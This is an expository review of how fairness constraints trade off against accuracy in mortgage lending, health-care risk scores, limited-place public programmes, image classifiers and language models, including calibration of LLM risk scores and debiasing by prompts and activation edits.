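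Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, use a causal model to try to construct the fairer world. In their version, a protected attribute such as race has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. This makes the base rates equal, which is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorem. They compare two methods of approximating this world, fairadapt and residual-based warping. Both use an assumed diagram of causes and effects to replace the features and outcomes of people in one group with the values at the corresponding ranks in the other group's distribution.

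They first simulated 25 pairs of datasets, each with one real-world and one fair-world dataset, and trained models on the real-world data with increasingly strong penalties for group differences in average predictions. Stronger penalties lowered the AUC on real-world test data but raised it on fair-world data and on data from both approximations.

The researchers then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Here they trained and tested models on each version of the data without a penalty. In the table, a fairness measure of 1 means no difference between the groups.

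| Data for training and testing | Demographic parity | False positive rates | False negative rates | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

The models seem to achieve near equality on every measure with almost no loss of AUC, but each AUC is measured against a different set of outcomes. The models trained on altered data predict altered approvals well, but that doesn't show how well they predict what happened to applicants. Even the original outcome is a lender's decision, not repayment.

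Leininger and colleagues treat the rising AUC under a penalty as evidence that the altered data approximate the fair world. They could check this in the simulation, where they had generated the fair world themselves, but nobody knows what the fair world is for the mortgage data. Removing group differences from the test outcomes tends to favour models that predict smaller differences, whether or not discrimination caused the original ones. The test can therefore show that a method removed the differences, but not that doing so made the data more accurate.

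Leininger and colleagues defend the fair world mainly as the world in which decisions ought to be made. A lender might accept that argument and still need to know how many borrowers will repay in the real world.

### Health costs instead of health needs

Sometimes a developer can check the recorded outcome against a better one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) does this for a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The extra care is for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicts patients' healthcare costs.

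The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

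The cause was unequal spending. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients' recorded costs were on par with those of healthier white patients at similar scores. The same score therefore corresponded to roughly the same cost in both groups but different levels of illness. Checking the score's calibration against cost would have missed the problem, just as checking the employer's model against the employer's ratings would.

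Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec reports that retraining the tool to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

Changing the target a model predicts can solve the problem without any fairness constraint. But the retrained model could look less accurate if the developer judged it only by how well it predicted cost. Unlike the employer, Obermeyer and colleagues had separate evidence about health, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. They didn't have to assume that both groups were equally healthy, and the data showed that the groups weren't.

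Outside evidence can also support assuming equal base rates. Blum and Stangl point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Without such evidence, a developer who imposes equality to correct the records may introduce a new error.

### Choosing a fixed number of people

A constraint can also cost very little without any bias in the records. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people or projects:

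- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, couldn't inspect all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to identify the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador who were most likely to drop out.
- A hypothetical programme could help 1,000 projects on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, that might not reach their funding goals.

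In each case, the researchers measured accuracy by the positive predictive value among those selected. They used group-specific thresholds to equalize true positive rates without changing the total number selected. They chose the thresholds on past data and tested them on data from a later period.

Before the adjustment, the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail data, and disparities reached 250% in the student data. The adjustment removed most of these disparities. Positive predictive value changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant. In the jail data, the result held for every list length tested.

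For example, suppose a programme has 100 places, and each of two groups contains 600 people who need help. A single risk threshold of 50% selects 60 people from group A, of whom 36 need help, and 40 from group B, of whom 24 do. The programme therefore reaches 6% of those in need in A and 4% in B. To equalize these rates, it moves 12 places from A to B. If the people who lose their places have an average risk of 51% and those who gain them have an average of 49%, the programme reaches 29.88 people in need in each group. The positive predictive value falls only from 60% to 59.8%.

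The constraint is cheap here because few places have to move and each exchange involves people of nearly equal risk. If the next people in line in group B had an average risk of only 30%, the programme would have to move about 15 places, and the positive predictive value would fall by about 3 points. In general, the number of correct selections lost is

places moved × (average risk of those removed − average risk of those added).

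Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they didn't test: when a programme has few places, the threshold is high, and people who need help are common on both sides of it. They expect larger losses when a programme has more places, or when the model predicts much worse for one group.

Later work supports this only in part. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measured the loss at different selection rates on six datasets. The loss was largest at low selection rates on Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets, at medium rates on the Dutch census and at high rates on the law student data. It found negligible losses at very low selection rates only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. Otherwise, the model can run out of likely positives in one group before it satisfies the constraint.

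*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that standard fairness criteria can cause an unbounded loss of utility when resources are limited, although it proposes a variant of equal opportunity with a bounded loss. This worst-case result is consistent with the small losses in Rodolfa and colleagues' four settings, but it rules out a general guarantee that the loss will be small. In the Broward County estimates, which also held the number of people detained fixed, the constraints raised violent crime by 4% to 9%.

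Even an accuracy loss near zero is measured against recorded outcomes. Johnson County's data record jail bookings, which depend partly on policing, and San Jose learns of most building violations only through inspections. If these records miss more cases in one group, the constraint could be improving the selections while measured accuracy stays the same. It could also be making the selections worse if it moves places towards a group whose cases are over-recorded.

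## Image classifiers and language models

The strongest results for constraining only the decision come from census tables, where ordinary gradient boosting probably gets close to the true risks. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) adds a later example, in which adjusting California income predictions to bring men's and women's positive predictive values together lowered accuracy only from 81.90% to 81.67%.

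Image classifiers and language models learn their own features from pixels or text. Their scores may be further from the true risks, which would weaken the guarantee that Hardt and colleagues proved for postprocessing. Separate cutoffs by race or age also require a record of each person's group, which a photograph doesn't come with. A language model may not produce a score to apply a cutoff to.

### Image classifiers

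Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets to see whether any method could narrow the gap between two groups without making predictions worse for either. Tuning every method separately on each dataset took more than 10,000 GPU hours in total.

The table compares ordinary training with two of the alternatives. RandAugment trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images and has no fairness criterion. GapReg penalizes differences between groups during training. Each cell gives accuracy and then the accuracy gap between groups in percentage points. For the two skin datasets, both numbers use AUC on a scale of 100 instead of accuracy.

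| Dataset and task | Groups | Ordinary training | RandAugment | GapReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 86.6, gap 6.8 | 86.7, gap 6.8 | 85.6, gap 5.9 |
| UTKFace, gender | Race | 92.8, gap 2.3 | 93.2, gap 2.3 | 92.5, gap 1.9 |
| FairFace, ethnicity | Gender | 66.8, gap 0.9 | 68.4, gap 1.4 | 65.0, gap 1.9 |
| Facet, visible face | Gender | 67.6, gap 4.3 | 67.8, gap 3.8 | 67.0, gap 6.3 |
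| HAM10000, malignant skin lesion | Age | 88.4, gap 4.1 | 89.1, gap 5.0 | 85.0, gap 3.1 |
| Fitz17k, malignant skin lesion | Skin type | 89.7, gap 2.9 | 91.3, gap 2.5 | 89.6, gap 1.8 |
| Waterbirds, bird species | Background | 85.6, gap 2.9 | 86.1, gap 3.1 | 86.5, gap 1.5 |

A well-tuned ordinary model often matched or beat the dedicated fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. The choice of optimizer and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and disparities. Using the same settings for every method can therefore favour the methods those settings suit, a problem similar to the unequal base models that Cruz and Hardt criticized.

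RandAugment, a data augmentation method, raised accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets that Tan and colleagues tested. The worse-off group gained on six and lost nothing on HAM10000. But the gap between groups narrowed only on Facet and Fitz17k, because the better-off group gained more on the other five. Tan and colleagues recommend augmentation on the grounds that it consistently improves parity without sacrificing performance, but their results support the claim about performance better than the claim about parity. Augmentation suits a developer who wants to help the worse-off group, but it is less reliable for one who wants equal accuracy.

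Penalties had clearer trade-offs. On the benchmark's scale, where 100 means exact equality, the GapReg penalty raised the equalized-odds score on CelebA from 81.9 to 93.9 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The MCDP penalty raised the demographic parity score on the same data from 67.2 to 93.1 but lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On Facet, GapReg made error rates more equal but widened the accuracy gap.

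OxonFair, the method closest to group-specific thresholds, adjusts the decision rule on validation data. On both skin datasets it scored above 99 for equalized odds and for demographic parity, while AUC stayed within 0.2 of ordinary training. AUC ignores the cutoff, so this result doesn't show how good the decisions were, although it resembles the one from census tables. About 86% of these lesions are benign, so a model that flagged no lesions as malignant would be about 86% accurate and score 100 on both criteria. If malignant lesions are more common in one group, decisions that nearly satisfy both criteria can't be very informative. On CelebA, UTKFace and Facet, OxonFair's error rates differed more between groups than the ordinary model's, perhaps because Tan and colleagues selected models by their accuracy in each group and not by equalized odds.

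Another image experiment doesn't show which stage is best either. Zhang and colleagues tested the training and decision versions of their OptFair method separately on CelebA. They left images out of their trial of combined stages because group labels are hard to integrate into image datasets. An unprocessing experiment on large image datasets would be a better test.

### Whether the gains last

Tan and colleagues also checked whether improvements on validation images held up on test images. They sorted each selected model by whether it helped both groups, only the worse-off group, or only the better-off group, or harmed both. The category was the same on the test images in 49 of 90 combinations of method and dataset. RandAugment was the only method whose category stayed the same on every dataset.

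In the skin experiments, the training and test images came from the same dataset. A new hospital would be a harder test because its cameras, patients and diagnostic habits may differ, so a fairness gain might not carry over. The benchmark also did not measure calibration, so a hospital can't infer from these results that a predicted 20% risk would mean the same for light and dark skin.

### Vision-language models

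Large vision-language models can answer written questions about an image without training on that task. Tan and colleagues asked 12 of them yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions from the five non-medical datasets. The table gives average accuracy and the average gap between groups.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B, 13B, 34B) | 68.2%, gap 3.9 | 69.9%, gap 5.7 | 70.8%, gap 7.3 |
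| Qwen2.5-VL (7B, 32B, 72B) | 77.4%, gap 2.9 | 72.7%, gap 7.7 | 78.4%, gap 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 67.3%, gap 10.5 | 73.5%, gap 2.1 | 75.8%, gap 3.2 |
| Llama (3.2 11B, 3.2 90B, 4 Scout 109B) | 74.5%, gap 10.1 | 76.0%, gap 11.1 | 78.7%, gap 5.1 |

The ordinary models trained for each task averaged 79.9% with a gap of 3.4 points. Larger vision-language models were usually more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but not consistently fairer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones.

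A fairness score can be misleading by itself. On CelebA, the largest LLaVA model had an equalized-odds score of 97.4, far above the ordinary model's 81.9. But it was right about whether people had wavy hair only 44.8% of the time, worse than random guessing, probably because it gave the same answer for most people.

Tan and colleagues left the skin datasets out of this comparison because the large models didn't provide calibrated probabilities for calculating AUC. AUC needs only a ranking, so even badly calibrated scores would have been enough, but a bare "yes" provides no ranking. Without scores, there is also no cutoff to adjust, so postprocessing would have to change some answers at random, as with the COMPAS flags.

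### Extracting a score from a language model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words or word fragments. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) describes how to turn these into a risk score. The prompt names the population, lists a person's features in short sentences, and asks a question with two lettered answers, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000. The score is

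probability of the letter for "yes" / (probability of the letter for "yes" + probability of the letter for "no").

Models tend to favour one position in a list, so the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. In a second method, they asked the model to write down a probability. They tested both methods on data about 160,000 people from the 2018 census survey. The next table shows results for four instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) and two conventional models trained on 1.5 million records.

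| Model | Calibration error, lettered answer | Calibration error, written probability | AUC, lettered answer | Accuracy, lettered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | 74% |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | 82% |

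Gemma ranked people better than the logistic regression did but was right only half as often, because it confidently predicted a high income for everyone. A cutoff of 0.5 is useless for such a score, but one chosen on labelled data could recover much of the lost accuracy. When a model ranks well but is badly calibrated, a developer can correct the problem after training, without access to the model's weights.

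The same score could also mean different things for different groups. Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people on average 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same chance of a high income, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. These were the worst cases among the models tested, and some models without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction. A single cutoff on Mixtral's scores would hold Black people to a higher standard. Separate cutoffs could treat people with equal chances equally in this case, so the usual objection to them would not apply.

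*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends postprocessing to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. One prompt asks whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Another asks for the defendant's race, on the assumption that the person is likely or unlikely to reoffend. Multiplying the two answers' probabilities gives

P(Y = y, G = g ∣ x) = P(Y = y ∣ x) × P(G = g ∣ x, Y = y),

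where x is the description of the person. These are the quantities that Xian and Zhao's rule needs when nobody has recorded the group, but a language model's guesses about race may be as badly calibrated as its guesses about income.

### Confidence when a group is mentioned

More recent work finds that calibration still varies with the group mentioned, although it mostly tests models' confidence in their answers rather than their estimates of a person's risk of some outcome. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), most models were worst calibrated on statements about trans and lesbian people from WinoQueer, a benchmark for anti-LGBTQ+ bias. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest errors, and Gemma-2-9B was the best calibrated.

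*Calibrated?* (2026) tested language models on medical questions after adding harmless mentions of the patient's sexual orientation or religion. Most models became less accurate. Calibration worsened even where accuracy changed little, and it worsened more when a question combined several mentions. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model, but its calibration still worsened significantly when a question indicated that the patient was homosexual.

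This matters for a common decision rule, in which the model answers when it is confident and passes other cases to a doctor. If the model's confidence is less reliable for some patients, a single confidence cutoff may let through more wrong answers about them or send too many of their cases to the doctor. Recalibrating by group could help, but only if the developer has enough questions with known answers about each group.

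The persona a model adopts can also affect its confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models' stated confidence shifted when they took on personas of different races, genders and ages, but their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly uniform across personas, whereas Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 were less confident when playing 18-to-24-year-olds. A developer who applies a threshold to stated confidence should therefore keep the persona fixed.

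### Prompts and edits to activations

Developers often try to debias a language model by telling it to ignore race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that such prompts worked well in simple hiring tests. But adding realistic context, such as a description of the company's culture or a limit on the number of hires, brought back biases of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair.

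Another option is to edit the model's activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model as it computes an answer. Suppose h is the list of activations at one layer and v is a direction of length 1 along which texts about men and women differ. Ablation removes that component:

edited h = h − (v · h)v.

Affine editing then adds a fixed amount c along the same direction:

edited h = h − (v · h)v + cv.

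If texts about women average 1 along v and texts about men average 3, setting c to 2 puts every text at the midpoint. Ablation would put every text at 0, which may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Both edits remove only the linear trace of gender, so the model may still recover gender from other patterns. As with the group-blind representations discussed earlier, these edits remove information before the model reaches a decision.

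Editing one attribute may leave another untouched. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. Alignment, the further training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions, had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and those of race and gender towards higher odds.

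Hiring experiments of this kind typically compare applications that are identical except for the candidate's group. This comparison is good for detecting bias but can't show whether a debiased model still picks the better candidates. To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers.

### Reporting real differences between groups

Some correct answers depend on group membership. The US military draft, for instance, has applied to men but not women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test from 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four concern values, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more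 Black Americans.

They use two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions with a warranted difference on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by that number plus the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike.

They resemble the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. Random guessing scores one third on each.

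Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. A model could do well on 32 of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed by never distinguishing between groups, which makes the gap less surprising. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

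Wang and colleagues then tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. On factual questions like this one, the prompts make the models less accurate. The drop was larger on the value-based questions, but only someone who shares the values behind the benchmark would consider that a loss. The affirmative action questions, for example, are based on the premise that such measures are needed to correct past discrimination.

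*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the value-based tests in October 2026 on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. It compared direct answers with answers revised after a debiasing prompt and with answers from a two-stage method described below. The table shows average results across the ten models.

| Questions | Difference awareness: direct | After debiasing prompt | Two-stage | Overall accuracy: direct | After debiasing prompt | Two-stage |
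|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 20% | 52% | 29% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 22% | 53% | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 41% | 85% | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 26% | 54% | 65% | 61% | 64% |

The debiasing figures average three prompts, one of which only repeats the question, so the other two probably had a larger effect. Overall accuracy fell much less than difference awareness because the models also made fewer unwarranted distinctions. On affirmative action, they answered about 74% of the equal-treatment questions correctly with a debiasing prompt, compared with 53% without one. GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on the affirmative action questions fell from 77% to 25%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 60% to 58%. Much like a higher cutoff, the prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

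### When there is no separate decision stage

A lender can ask a language model for a repayment probability and apply a separate cutoff to make the decision. The developer can then measure calibration and set cutoffs as with any other score. When the model writes an explanation of employment law or a recommendation letter, there is no single outcome to predict and no cutoff to adjust. Developers can change such text with prompts, further training or edits to activations, but these methods affect how the model produces the whole answer.

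The two-stage method tries to create a decision stage within the text by having the model first state whether the question calls for equal treatment or for recognizing a difference, and then answer with that label in its context. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

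The affirmative action results are weaker evidence for that conclusion. Difference awareness rose to 85%, but correct answers to the equal-treatment questions fell from about 53% to 25%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Eight of the ten models had labelled more than 95% of the questions as calling for a difference, although only half did. But the method improved overall accuracy by about 11 and 12 points on the two sets about harmful assumptions and phrases.

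Zhang, Wang and colleagues also looked for separate internal representations of the two principles. In seven open models, they switched off the 100 neurons per layer most associated with the principle a question called for. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions with a warranted difference and by 20 on the others, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But they chose the neurons separately for each question, using the correct label, so a developer couldn't use this edit on new questions.

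They then tested how much the first-stage labels mattered by replacing them with either the correct labels or the opposite ones. On affirmative action, average accuracy was 77% with correct labels and 38% with opposite ones, so a better first stage would help considerably. Accuracy was 41% and 39% on harmful assumptions, and 73% and 70% on harmful phrases. On these two sets, the models gave much the same answers whichever label they were given, unlike in lending, where a cutoff determines the decision once the score is known.
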